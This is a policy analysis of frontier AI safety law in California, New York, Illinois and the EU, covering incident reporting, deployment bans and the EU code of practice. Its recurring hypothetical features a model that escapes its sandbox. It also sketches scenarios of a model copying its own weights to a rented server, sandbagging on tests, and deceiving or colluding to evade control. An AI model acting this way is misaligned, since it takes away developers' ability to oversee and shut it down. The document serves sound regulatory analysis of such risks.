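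The July version of the bill would have made it harder for a developer to justify not reporting a model's escape. It required developers to set thresholds for "dangerous capabilities," including the capacity to evade a developer's control, and to report when a model first reached one. An escape would have been strong evidence that the model had reached the threshold for evading control.

The category for stolen weights changed at least as much. If a foreign spy copied the weights of a leading model, the July version would have required a report. Under the enacted law, the theft is a critical safety incident only if it causes injury or death. The whistleblower chapter's slightly wider definition includes property damage from stolen weights, but it only helps determine which employees the law protects.

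These conditions fit poorly with the law's stated purpose. According to its findings, timely reports should let the government respond when advanced capabilities emerge that "may pose a threat to the public", but three of the four categories of incident apply only after harm has occurred.

### Who asked for the changes

The committee had approved the wider version by 10 votes to 0. According to its September analysis, the later amendments narrowed the bill to address opponents' concerns. The analysis does not identify who requested each change, but many of the changes match the letters opponents sent in July.

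The Chamber of Progress, a technology trade association, called the definition of catastrophic risk vague and the evasion of human control a "highly abstract" risk. It feared that companies would face investigations over what a model might do rather than what it had done. The Chamber of Commerce's coalition complained that the bill used three overlapping terms: catastrophic risk, dangerous capability and critical safety incident. It also pointed out that existing software can "assist in a cyberattack", which the bill counted as a dangerous capability.

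The September text merged dangerous capabilities into the definition of catastrophic risk. It covered crimes by a model only if the model acted with "no meaningful" human oversight, where the July text had required only "limited human intervention". It also excluded risks from information already public, from lawful federal activity, and from models that did not materially contribute to the harm. The coalition had raised each of these exclusions in its July letter. It had also asked the Legislature to accept existing model cards in place of new reports, and the final law does so. The September text also removed whistleblower protection for contractors, which went further than the coalition had asked. The coalition had objected to classing contractors as employees but had suggested a different term that would still cover them.

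The coalition asked for companies to have at least 60 days to correct a violation before facing a penalty. The July version allowed 30 days for minor first violations, but the final law allows none. The maximum penalty fell from $10 million to $1 million for repeated, knowing and dangerous violations, but rose from $10,000 to $1 million for unknowing and harmless ones. In September the coalition still opposed the bill unless legislators amended it further.

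Anthropic supported the September version and contrasted its disclosure requirements with the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047. SB 53 resembles Anthropic's July 2024 proposal, including the 15-day deadline for incident reports. It omits the other half of that proposal, which would have made a company share liability for a catastrophe if its poor protocol contributed to it.

In July the committee added a requirement that developers disclose whether they could promptly shut down the copies of their models that they owned and controlled. SB 1047 would have gone further by requiring developers to have that ability. The September text drops the disclosure requirement, but the deletion is not in the committee's list of changes. The committee did say that the amendments simplified the disclosure requirements, which may refer to this deletion among others, but it gave no specific reason.

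The deletion matters because loss of control includes being unable to shut a system down. Vagueness is an unlikely reason for it, since whether a company can promptly switch off its own copies of a system is one of the clearer questions in the bill. A framework must still describe how the company responds to critical safety incidents, but that description need not mention shutdown.

### The argument from uncertain definitions

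SB 53's history offers a test of one argument for disclosure laws, which is that lawmakers should require reports until key terms are defined more clearly. Nobody can yet say precisely when a model is out of control or how much risk is too much. If a ban relied on such terms, a company could not tell whether releasing a model was legal, and if it guessed wrong, it could lose a product or face a heavy fine.

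The argument is sound for bans, but a duty to report incidents also needs a definition of an incident, and trade groups attacked SB 53's definitions as vague even though the bill banned no models. Early signs of trouble, such as a model that misleads the people monitoring it, are hard to define. The September text relied much more heavily on death and injury, which are easy to define. This made the duty clearer but left companies with little to report until someone was hurt. The reasoning then becomes circular, because lawmakers choose disclosure to gather evidence for sharper definitions but can't get that evidence without them.

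A vague reporting duty also does less harm than a vague ban. A company that mistakenly holds back a safe model loses sales, while mistakenly reporting a harmless incident takes only some staff time, and the report is exempt from the public records law. Uncertainty is therefore a weak reason for narrowing a reporting duty as far as SB 53 did. A reporting duty can still be too vague, because companies that fear a $1 million penalty might report every oddity, and the Office of Emergency Services would have to review all the reports.

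Legislators could have made the reporting duty both clear and early. The July provision on thresholds let each developer define the trigger in a document that it had to publish anyway. The law could also have listed plain events, such as an unauthorized connection from a test environment. A developer could set its thresholds too high, and a list would miss events that legislators did not foresee. But the threshold provision was already in the bill, and legislators removed it. Uncertain definitions can explain only part of that decision, and industry opposition probably explains more.

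The law requires California's Department of Technology to recommend each year, starting by January 2027, whether to change the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". This review does not cover the definition of a critical safety incident.

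## New York's RAISE Act: a ban enacted and then removed

On June 12, 2025, both houses of the New York Legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, sponsored by Assemblymember Alex Bores and State Senator Andrew Gounardes. It contained a deployment ban much like the one Newsom had vetoed in California the previous September. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December, but only after its sponsors agreed to replace most of it with the text of California's SB 53. The replacement has no ban, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027.

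### The bill of June 2025

A single sentence in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) barred large developers from deploying any frontier model if doing so posed "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Critical harm meant death or serious injury to at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage, caused either by a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon or by a model acting with "no meaningful human intervention" in a way that would be a serious crime if a human did it. As with SB 1047, the ban covered a model that nobody could stop only if the model threatened harm of this kind and size. But the act did require developers to describe how they tested whether a model could evade their control in a way that made such harm more likely.

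"Deploying" a model included using it inside the company, with exceptions for training, development, evaluation and legal compliance. In the invented case from May, the company could have kept using the escaped model to improve that same model. Using it to work on the billing software would have counted as deployment. Using it to build a successor would also have counted, on a strict reading.

The bill would have allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and up to $30 million for later ones, and the attorney general could also have sought an injunction. SB 1047 had allowed fines only if a violation caused harm or an imminent threat. The RAISE Act had no such condition, so New York could have fined a company for a release that hurt nobody. But such a case would have been difficult to win because the bill gave courts no factors for judging whether a risk was unreasonable. A separate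 clause imposed a risk-management duty by requiring "appropriate safeguards" against the same risk before deployment.

The RAISE Act did not require an outside audit, although some summaries say it did. The June 3 version, published by the New York State Senate, would have made each large developer hire an independent auditor every year and would have protected whistleblowers, including contractors and unpaid advisers. The next version, which PolicyRisk's *New York S 6953* dates to June 9, dropped both provisions, and developers only had to review their own safety protocols once a year. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) still lists an independent audit among the act's requirements, but the text that Hochul signed contains none.

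The definition of a "safety incident" covered critical harm itself and four other kinds of event: a model acting on its own without a user's request, the theft or escape of model weights, a critical failure of controls, and unauthorized use. These four counted even if nobody was hurt, but only if they provided "demonstrable evidence" of an increased risk of critical harm. The developer had to report an incident to the attorney general and the state's emergency services division within 72 hours of learning of it or having good reason to believe it had occurred.

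### The bargain with Hochul

New York governors can hold a bill until the end of the year and then sign it on condition that legislators pass agreed changes in the next session. These changes are called chapter amendments, as MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* explains.

Hochul took almost six months to respond to the bill. On December 9, she sent the sponsors a version with their entire text crossed out, according to sources who spoke to David Dayen of *The American Prospect*. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025) reported that the replacement text was almost identical to SB 53. She reportedly threatened a veto if the sponsors refused.

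In ten days of negotiation, the sponsors recovered some of what Hochul had removed, but not the ban. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) lists their gains, which included the 72-hour deadline, more detailed safety plans and a new state office for AI. Gounardes later told the San Francisco Public Press that Hochul's office had insisted on following California and that the sponsors could not persuade it otherwise. Bores still presented the deal as proof that SB 53 was "not the ceiling on AI safety".

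Hochul signed the original bill on December 19, 2025, and Bores introduced the agreed replacement on January 6. The Senate passed it 58 to 1 on January 28, the Assembly passed it on March 11, and Hochul signed it on March 27, according to PolicyRisk's *New York S 8828*.

That was slightly late, because the original act was due to take effect on the 90th day after it became law, March 19. Digital Policy Alert's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* gives the same date. For eight days, therefore, New York seems to have had a ban on deploying unreasonably risky models, until Hochul's second signature repealed the ban and moved the act's effective date to 2027.

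The table compares the text that Hochul signed in December with its replacement, which the New York State Assembly (2026) printed in January.

| Provision | Signed December 2025 | Amended March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment ban | No deployment that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm | None |
| Outside audit | None; the developer reviews its own protocol every year | None; the developer reviews its own framework every year |
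| Reportable incident | Critical harm, or one of four kinds of event that shows an increased risk of it | California's four categories, three of which require actual harm |
| Deadline | 72 hours | 72 hours, or 24 if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| Companies covered | Those that have trained a frontier model and spent over $100 million on computing power to train such models | Those that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in annual revenue |
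| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million for later violations; court orders | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Oversight office | No new office; existing agencies receive reports | New office in the Department of Financial Services, with power to make rules |

The new threshold excludes a company that spends heavily on training but does not yet earn much. The original act had also covered smaller models trained on the output of a frontier model, if that training cost more than $5 million. One source told Issie Lapowsky that dropping this provision "just let China off the hook", because the Chinese company DeepSeek had reportedly trained models this way (*New York's governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act*).

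The San Francisco Public Press describes the change to incident reporting as a move from prevention to forensics. This is mostly accurate, because only one item on California's list, a model deceiving its developer, can require a report before any harm occurs.

### Vagueness and consistency with California

Hochul complained in her approval memo that the bill would impose "broad compliance obligations" without "adequate specificity", as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports. The changes she listed were published frameworks, 72-hour incident reports and a new office. The memo did not mention the ban, and neither did Newsom's veto message.

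The phrase "unreasonable risk" is vague, and a company would have had to guess before each release how a judge would interpret it. Reason Foundation's *New York’s RAISE Act expands executive power over AI* objected that the phrase gave the attorney general extraordinary discretion, which overstates the attorney general's power because a judge would have made the final decision. The usual remedy for a vague standard is to have an agency define it more precisely. Hochul's deal created an agency with rulemaking power that could have done this, though it might have failed because there was no accepted way to measure the risk. The sponsors and Hochul deleted the duty instead of making it specific.

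*Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* (Andrews) reports that Hochul also defended the match with California as a "unified benchmark" for the leading technology states. The industry group Tech:NYC (2025) welcomed it as a step toward "reducing patchwork policy".

Consistency is a good reason to share definitions and forms, because classifying the same incident in two ways wastes a company's time. It is a weaker reason to drop the ban, because a company can publish what California requires and still not release models that New York forbids. A more serious problem with the ban is that a developer would be unlikely to withhold a model from New York alone, so one state's ban might determine what the whole country could use.

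Andreessen Horowitz had already made this concern a constitutional argument. *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI* (Perault and Ramaswamy, 2025) argued that states may not impose burdens on interstate commerce that far outweigh the local benefits. This argument is stronger against a ban than against a duty to publish. But Perault and Ramaswamy also used it against proposals in California, where the main frontier AI bill by then was SB 53, so removing the ban might not have satisfied them.

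Matching California too closely would also have made New York's law less useful, because SB 53 already binds the large developers and its benefits extend beyond California. Lapowsky points out that a copy in New York would mainly have let a second attorney general punish the same violations. The final law goes beyond SB 53 on several smaller points, so Hochul cannot have required strict consistency. The wish for consistency explains why she started from SB 53 better than it explains why the ban could not be one of the additions.

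### Federal pressure

An attempt in Congress to stop states from regulating AI failed in the summer of 2025 (Carnegie Endowment, 2025), and a second attempt, through the annual defense bill, failed that December. On December 11, President Trump signed an executive order that told federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that impede a "minimally burdensome national standard". An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the administration would have to rely on lawsuits or on threats to withhold federal money.

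Hochul sent her rewrite to the sponsors two days before Trump signed the order. He had already announced that he would sign one, which may have influenced her, but the timing is the only evidence for this. She was defiant in public, writing when she signed the act that the federal government "doesn't care about protecting you from the harms of AI".

Removing the ban would also have been a poor defense against the order. Davis Wright Tremaine expected federal lawyers to argue that the act's disclosure requirements were "compelled speech" that violated the First Amendment. That argument would apply to the disclosure requirements, which New York kept, but not to the ban, because a ban on releasing a model does not require a company to say anything.

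Events in Utah suggest that keeping a bill modest did not prevent White House opposition either. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) reported that the White House pressed Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator, to drop an AI transparency bill in early 2026. Fiefia defied the administration and later won a race for the state Senate.

### Lobbying and the campaign against Bores

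There is good evidence that the technology industry campaigned against the RAISE Act. NetChoice and the American Innovators Network, a group backed by Andreessen Horowitz, pressed Hochul to reject it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Groups Ramp Up Lobbying With NY Gov. Hochul on AI Measure* (2025). The network spent more than $100,000 on digital advertisements and sent New Yorkers text messages in the weeks before her deadline. The investor Ron Conway, who had opposed the bill for months, held a fundraiser for her, as did Tech:NYC. Her rewrite then removed key provisions that the industry opposed, Bloomberg Government reported in *NY’s Hochul Seeks Narrower AI Regulatory Bill Opposed by Tech* (2025) after seeing the document.

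Whether the campaign caused the rewrite can only be inferred. One person who had seen Hochul's proposal told Lapowsky that a super PAC, a political group that can raise and spend unlimited sums, had "scared her", but called this a gut reaction. Hochul's spokesperson denied that donations had any effect on government decisions. The bill's supporters gave money too. In October, Bores co-hosted a fundraiser that brought in nearly $250,000 for Hochul's campaign. Dayen's sources suspected that she had held the bill for so long to collect money from both sides.

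Gounardes is probably the best witness, since he took part in the negotiations. He told the San Francisco Public Press that "we felt a lot of pressure from the VC [venture capital] community". This is direct evidence of pressure on the sponsors, but he did not say what had persuaded Hochul. Fox News reported that Bores blamed Big Tech more bluntly, but he was running for Congress against industry-funded opposition.

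Accounts also differ on what the industry wanted. A representative of Tech:NYC had said publicly that the bill should look more like California's law. Lapowsky's sources said that the group privately preferred some of the RAISE Act's language, and that Hochul's proposal went further than the group had asked. If they are right, Hochul did more than follow the local lobbyists' requests, perhaps because she found it easier to defend a text that another Democratic governor had already signed.

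Public opinion does not explain her choice. In polls, 84 percent of New Yorkers supported the bill, and 73 of the 79 letters legislators received were in favor.

The super PAC was Leading the Future, whose funders include Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It released its first advertisement against Bores the week Hochul sent her rewrite, and had spent about $8 million against him by the Democratic primary on June 23, 2026, which he lost to Micah Lasher. Nearly all of this spending came after the sponsors had given up the ban, so at most the threat of spending could have affected the deal.

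It is also unclear how much Leading the Future's spending contributed to Bores's defeat. Groups supporting Bores spent $19.4 million, more than twice as much as Leading the Future, according to figures from the news site Transformer that The Verge Today repeated. Lasher had the backing of the retiring congressman, Jerry Nadler, and a super PAC backed by Michael Bloomberg spent $10 million to support him (NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler’s Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary*). Nathan Calvin of Encode told Axios that Leading the Future had not even celebrated the result because "they know they were not responsible for it". Calvin opposes the group, but Fortune (2026) similarly concluded that AI companies' political spending across 35 elections had brought them very little.

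Newsday reported that Bores had warned during the campaign that the spending would deter other lawmakers from regulating AI. It could deter them even if the advertisements changed few votes, because legislators considering similar bills would still notice that Bores had faced $8 million in attack advertisements. This effect would be hard to detect, since there is no record of bills that legislators decide not to introduce.

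### Where New York is stricter than California

The best-known difference is New York's 72-hour reporting deadline. California allows 15 days from discovery of an incident, while New York's 72 hours can start as soon as the developer has facts that support a reasonable belief that one has occurred. But New York's faster deadline applies to the same narrow list of incidents as California's. In the May case, the original act would have required a report by Thursday if the escape counted as evidence of increased risk. Under the amended act, the company would probably decide that it had nothing to report.

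New York also requires a framework to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each risk. California requires it to describe how the developer "approaches" each risk, and dropped a similar demand for detail before SB 53 passed. The difference could matter in court because both states can penalize a company for breaking its own framework, and a detailed promise is easier to enforce. Repeat violations can cost $3 million in New York, compared with $1 million in California.

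The new office may matter more than any of these differences. It can require further reports and publications, including information about what happened after an incident. Large developers must also send it regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from internal use, as in California, but they need its agreement for any schedule other than every three months. The office can only add requirements about information, so it could not restore the ban by regulation.

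Under one clause, no large developer may "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in New York without filing a disclosure statement and paying its share of the office's costs. This resembles licensing, but the statement covers only the company's identity, addresses, owners and contacts, and the office does not have to judge whether any model is safe. A company that fails to file faces a penalty of $1,000 a day, which is trivial for a business with more than $500 million in revenue.

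New York's law is weaker than California's on whistleblowing. The protections in the first June version of the RAISE Act were removed and never restored, so the act would not protect the engineer who read the logs if she reported her employer.

### Illinois adds an audit

Illinois became the third state with a law of this kind on July 6, 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. The act closely follows the definitions and thresholds in California's and New York's laws, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), and it adds stronger duties on internal whistleblower reporting. It also stops local governments from regulating AI, and its maximum penalties match New York's. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) describes the three state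 laws together as "essentially a national framework".

The main addition in the Illinois law is an annual independent audit, which legislators in California and New York had both removed from their bills. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, call it a significant step beyond the other two laws. Governor Pritzker signed the law less than two weeks after Bores lost his primary, so the campaign against Bores evidently did not deter every politician from going beyond California.

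The act takes effect on January 1, 2027, but the audits begin a year later, as Latham & Watkins note. The auditor will check whether a developer has complied with the law. If the company in the May case promises in its framework to read sandbox logs every Monday, and does so, it can pass that part of the audit even though a model was running uncontrolled on its network all weekend.

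## The EU AI Act and its code of practice: a duty to keep risk acceptable

The EU's AI Act entered into force on August 1, 2024, two months before Newsom vetoed SB 1047. It regulates AI in many settings, from medical devices to border control, and its chapter on general-purpose models requires developers of the most capable ones to assess and reduce the risks their models create, whereas California and New York require developers to describe how they do this and follow what they describe. A code of practice published in July 2025 explains what the EU duty involves. Companies that sign it promise not to release a model until they have judged its risk acceptable.

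### What the Act bans outright

Article 5 of the Act lists forbidden AI practices. The European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), the first annual review of the list, describes them as practices, such as manipulation, exploitation and surveillance, that inherently violate fundamental rights and EU values. For example, an employer may not use AI to read workers' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. None of the bans refers to loss of control, so a company that cannot shut down its own model does not violate Article 5 for that reason alone.

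The annual review is also unlikely to produce a ban on loss of control. The Commission, the EU's executive body, considers a new ban only if a practice undermines EU values or rights and other EU laws leave a gap. To find such practices, it sorted 3,791 incidents reported between January 2024 and May 2025 and set aside those that involved only hypothetical risks, which would have excluded loss of control in the narrow sense. Most participating member states saw no need to change the list of bans, and the Commission's report never mentions loss of control. One government suggested a somewhat related ban, on AI systems intended to develop or distribute malware. The Commission thought existing laws seemed to cover that danger but flagged it for monitoring.

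The review did find a gap for AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. Lawmakers banned both kinds of system in an amendment that took effect in July 2026. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, hosts a copy as *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). A legislature can describe such images precisely and point to the victims, but it could do neither for a model that might one day escape human control.

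### Systemic risk

The Act bases its rules for the most capable general-purpose models on "systemic risk". This is a risk specific to such models that can spread at scale and that significantly affects the EU market because of the models' reach or their effects on health, safety, rights or society. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in California and New York.

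The developer must notify the Commission when a model meets the conditions. The Commission can also designate other models, using criteria that include a model's autonomy and the tools it has access to, according to the law firm Hannes Snellman's *Chapter V*. These criteria have more to do with loss of control than training compute does. They also partly answer Newsom's objection to compute thresholds, since the Commission could designate a small but capable model like o1-mini if it noticed the model in time.

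The Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* sets out four further duties for developers of these models. They must test their models, including by attacking them, report serious incidents, and protect the models and the computers that run them against intruders. The fourth duty, which the American states don't impose, is to "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks" from the development, release or use of a model.

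The Act raises loss of control in its preamble, not in Article 55. *Recital 110* lists dangers that deserve attention, including "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" and models that copy themselves or train other models. A recital helps courts interpret a law but imposes no duty, so a company could have argued that the Act left it free to decide whether loss of control was a systemic risk. Companies that signed the code of practice can no longer make that argument.

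The Act also covers some internal use. A company can normally avoid the rules for general-purpose models if it uses its own model only for internal processes that are not essential to serving customers and do not affect anyone's rights. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that this exception does not apply to models with systemic risk. If the company in the May case used the escaped model to work on its billing software, it could not rely on the exception. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model exempts research before release, but lawyers disagree about how far that exemption extends.

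### Drafting the code

The Commission asked independent experts to write the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues wrote the relevant chapter, on safety and security, and Bengio chaired one of the working groups. Signing the code is voluntary, but the duties in Article 55 are mandatory. A signatory can point to the code to demonstrate compliance, although following it is not conclusive proof. A company that does not sign must show the Commission another adequate way of complying.

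The first draft of the code of practice, in November 2024, listed both loss of control and large-scale discrimination as systemic risks. The third draft, in March 2025, made assessing discrimination optional, but every signatory must still assess loss of control. The preamble to the Act mentions both risks, so the drafters could have kept both mandatory. By contrast, California legislators narrowed the duty to report loss of control that same year.

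Industry objected less to the duty to keep risk acceptable than to other parts of the code. In February 2025 Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, criticized the draft rules on copyright and outside testing. The final code still requires outside evaluators, with exceptions. In July, executives from dozens of European companies asked the EU to delay parts of the Act itself for two years.

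Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the code in the summer of 2025. Meta refused, so it has to satisfy Article 55 in some other way. Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, wrote that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which deals with loss of control, and complained that the rest would harm innovation. The European Commission later wrote in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* that most of the relevant developers had signed the code and were applying it.

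### Scenarios and tests

Each signatory first writes a framework, much as in California, and must send an unredacted copy to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. The framework must be at least "state of the art", which the code defines as going beyond the best practice developers accept among themselves. The company must review it at least once a year after release, and sooner if an incident or a near miss suggests that a model's risk is no longer acceptable.

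The company then identifies the systemic risks of a particular model. It must search for risks itself, but the code requires it to include four: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks; large-scale cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. The code uses the wide definition of loss of control and lists possible causes, including deception, self-replication, resistance to having goals changed, and a model building other AI systems on its own. An appendix adds tendencies that could contribute, including collusion with other models and "lawlessness", which means acting without reasonable regard for legal duties that would bind a person in the same position.

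For each risk, the company writes scenarios of how harm could occur. In one scenario for loss of control, a coding model might find a flaw in its sandbox and copy its own weights to a rented server, leaving the company unable to find every copy. Testers would use this scenario to decide what to check: whether the model can find such flaws, whether it can rent a server, and whether it would try to do either without being asked.

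The tests must meet several conditions that matter especially for loss of control. Testers must guard against "sandbagging", in which a model deliberately performs badly because it has detected a test. They must give the model the tools it is likely to have in real use. Where appropriate, they also get access to a version with the fewest safeguards, since a model that refuses to attack a sandbox may still be able to do it. The code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations. Qualified outside evaluators must also test the model, unless the company has searched and found none, or the model is no more dangerous than one that already counts as safe.

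That last exception lets a company use an older model as the safe comparison even if the model never went through the full assessment. The model must have reached the market before the code came out, and the company must know enough about it and have no other reason to think its risk unacceptable.

At the end of the analysis, the company estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. It may use numbers or words such as "moderate" or "unlikely". The drafters probably had little choice but to allow words, because a developer that had to state the annual probability of losing control of a model would be making the number up.

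### Deciding whether to proceed

Under Measure 4.1 of the code, the company sets its acceptance criteria, which are the levels of risk used to decide whether it may go ahead. For the four compulsory risks, these must be measurable tiers that refer to what the model can do, though the company may also consider the model's tendencies. At least one tier must be higher than any the model has reached. The company must explain why its tiers keep the risk acceptable and leave a safety margin for weak tests, later improvements in the model and safeguards that fail.

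Suppose the company in the May case has signed the code. It bases its tiers for loss of control on how often a model breaks out of a standard sandbox when engineers switch off its safeguards and tell it to try. A model reaches the second tier at 10 escapes in 100 attempts. It reaches the third if it can also copy itself to an outside computer and keep running there for a day. Because the tests may not reveal everything the model can do, the company adds a margin and treats 5 escapes as enough for the second tier.

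In April the model escapes 7 times and never manages to copy itself. It reaches the second tier only because of the margin. The company's framework allows a second-tier model to go on sale only if the monitoring software stops at least 95 of 100 escape attempts. The software stops 97, so the company judges the risk acceptable and plans to launch in June.

Then, over a weekend in May, the model escapes while fixing bugs, and the monitoring software fails to stop it. The April tests measured what the model could do when engineers asked, so the escape adds evidence about what it does without being asked. A signatory may reuse earlier parts of an assessment only while they are still appropriate, and after the escape the April results no longer meet that condition.

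Measure 4.2 now applies. A signatory "will only proceed" with developing, selling or using a model if it has determined that the risk is acceptable. Otherwise it must take measures such as delaying or restricting the release, add safeguards, and then repeat the risk identification, analysis and decision. The company therefore has to delay the June launch at least until it has repaired the sandbox, improved the monitoring and found out why the model looked for a way out.

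On paper this duty goes further than the ban in SB 1047, because the code covers development itself, while SB 1047 exempted training and reasonable evaluation. A company could presumably still retrain the model to make it safer, because the code counts that as a safeguard. The code's description of loss of control includes the inability to shut a model down, but none of its eight examples of safety measures is a reliable way to do so.

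Suppose a rival sets its second tier at 50 escapes, with a margin that lowers the line to 40. The same model, with its 7 escapes, falls far below that line. The rival's framework would require no special monitoring, and the rival could have approved the launch in April without the extra work the first company had to do. The code sets no number for deciding which company is right. It requires both to justify their lines, but whether anyone can measure such tiers reliably is disputed.

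### Reports to the AI Office

Before release, the company writes a Model Report for the AI Office. The report must explain in detail why the risk is acceptable, which developments would undermine that conclusion, and how the company decided to proceed. It must also describe how the company uses the model to develop or oversee other models. Finally, it must include the test results, with at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test. The office can compare the company's reasoning with some of the raw evidence, while readers of a published framework in California cannot.

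The company need only provide the report by the time the model reaches the market. It may delay the full version by up to 15 business days if it sends an interim version immediately and the office thinks it is acting in good faith. For its most capable models, the company must then send further reports at least every six months, with some exceptions.

The code's signatories publish summaries of their frameworks and reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risk. The EU relies on a regulator reading confidential documents, while California gives more weight to publication.

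Deadlines for reporting a serious incident run from the moment the company becomes aware of its model's involvement:

| What the model's involvement led to | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or a model copying its own weights | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
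| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights rules | 15 days |

The same deadlines apply if the company considers the connection reasonably likely. It must then send updates at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. The first report covers the chain of events and the company's response, and the final one must add an analysis of the causes.

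In the May case, the company would have to report the escape by Saturday if it was a serious cybersecurity breach. It probably was, since the model exploited a flaw and entered a network without permission, and a breach can count as serious even if nobody is hurt. This is an advantage over California's law.

The company would have one good argument against reporting the break-in. The Act defines a serious incident as one that leads to death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental rights rules. Under the code, the Act's definitions prevail over the code's own, so a break-in with none of these results would be only a near miss. The company would have to take a near miss into account in its risk assessment, but it would not have to send an incident report within five days. A regulator would have good reason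 to reject this reading, because it would leave the code's cybersecurity category with little effect.

### What the Commission can do

The duties for developers took effect on August 2, 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later. The AI Office now has sole authority to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026), so developers do not face 27 national regulators.

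The office can evaluate a model itself. The European Commission's text of *Article 92* allows this if the company's documents do not settle whether it is complying, or to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after a warning from the Act's panel of scientists. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the details. It took effect on August 10, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026). The Commission can ask for a model's weights and source code, and for all the access that the company's own employees have. It can also make the company turn off any logging of what the evaluators do. Without those logs, a developer would find it harder to prepare a model for the test.

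The Commission spent months asking Anthropic for access to its Mythos model before the company agreed in June 2026, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). Article 92 does not mention release or require developers to wait for the result of an evaluation, although the same news story describes the new power as a right to evaluate models before their release in the EU.

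If the office finds a problem, *Article 93* lets the Commission request that the developer reduce the risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Read literally, the Article oddly makes it procedurally easier to take a model off the market than to have it made safer. The Commission may request measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which deal mainly with documentation, copyright and having a representative in the EU, but the clause leaves out Article 55, which covers systemic risk. The Commission can request better safeguards against a systemic risk only after an evaluation raises "serious and substantiated concern", while a request to restrict, withdraw or recall the model needs only to be "necessary and appropriate".

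The Commission can back its requests with fines. *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, on ai-act-law.eu, lists ignoring a requested measure as one of four grounds for a fine, along with breaking the Act's rules, withholding or falsifying information, and refusing access to a model. The maximum is 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the European Commission's text of *Article 101*. For a company with €50 billion in turnover, that is €1.5 billion, while California's maximum is $1 million per violation. To impose a fine, the Commission has to show that the company acted intentionally or negligently.

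The July regulation adds an emergency power for the Commission to keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings. The Commission can use this power if the model poses an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects, and if it makes a preliminary finding that the company has broken the law. This is the closest EU law comes to a deployment ban for loss of control. However, Articles 92 and 93 contain no such power, and a company subject to it might argue that the Commission cannot create one in a regulation about procedure.

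### A conditional ban or self-regulation?

Measure 4.2 resembles a conditional ban, because a signatory may not proceed while the risk is unacceptable. It applies to both released and unreleased models. Its legal support comes from Article 55, which also binds companies that refused to sign the code. A developer cannot avoid the restriction by staying vague, as it can in California, because the code requires measurable tiers for loss of control. If the first company had launched in June anyway, the AI Office could have cited the company's own framework as evidence that it had failed to mitigate a known risk.

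The developer decides how much risk is acceptable, runs most of the tests and judges whether the model has passed. The word "acceptable" comes from the code, not from Article 55, which requires developers to mitigate systemic risks without saying how far. A company can revise its risk tiers after an unfavourable result, as long as it records the reasons and keeps its framework in line with the state of the art. That benchmark constrains a company that is much laxer than its competitors. It is a weaker constraint if all of them lower their standards together, because the code bases best practice on what developers accept.

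The two readings lead to different results when nobody knows how dangerous a model is. Under licensing, the model stays off the market until the regulator approves it. Under the EU rules, the developer is supposed to allow for the uncertainty through a safety margin, but if it judges the risk acceptable, it can put the model on the market, and the Commission has to build a case against it. The developer therefore regulates itself until release and is supervised only afterward. This order matters a good deal for a danger that might be irreversible, because supervision could come too late.

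Even so, the arrangement avoids a weakness of SB 1047 and of New York's original RAISE Act, which left judges to decide whether a risk was unreasonable. The EU gives that question to a specialist office that can examine the model and negotiate. If a developer offers to add safeguards, the Commission can make the offer binding and close the matter. The company then learns what the law requires of its model without risking a fine for guessing wrong. But the Commission and developers may settle the standard in private, one company at a time.

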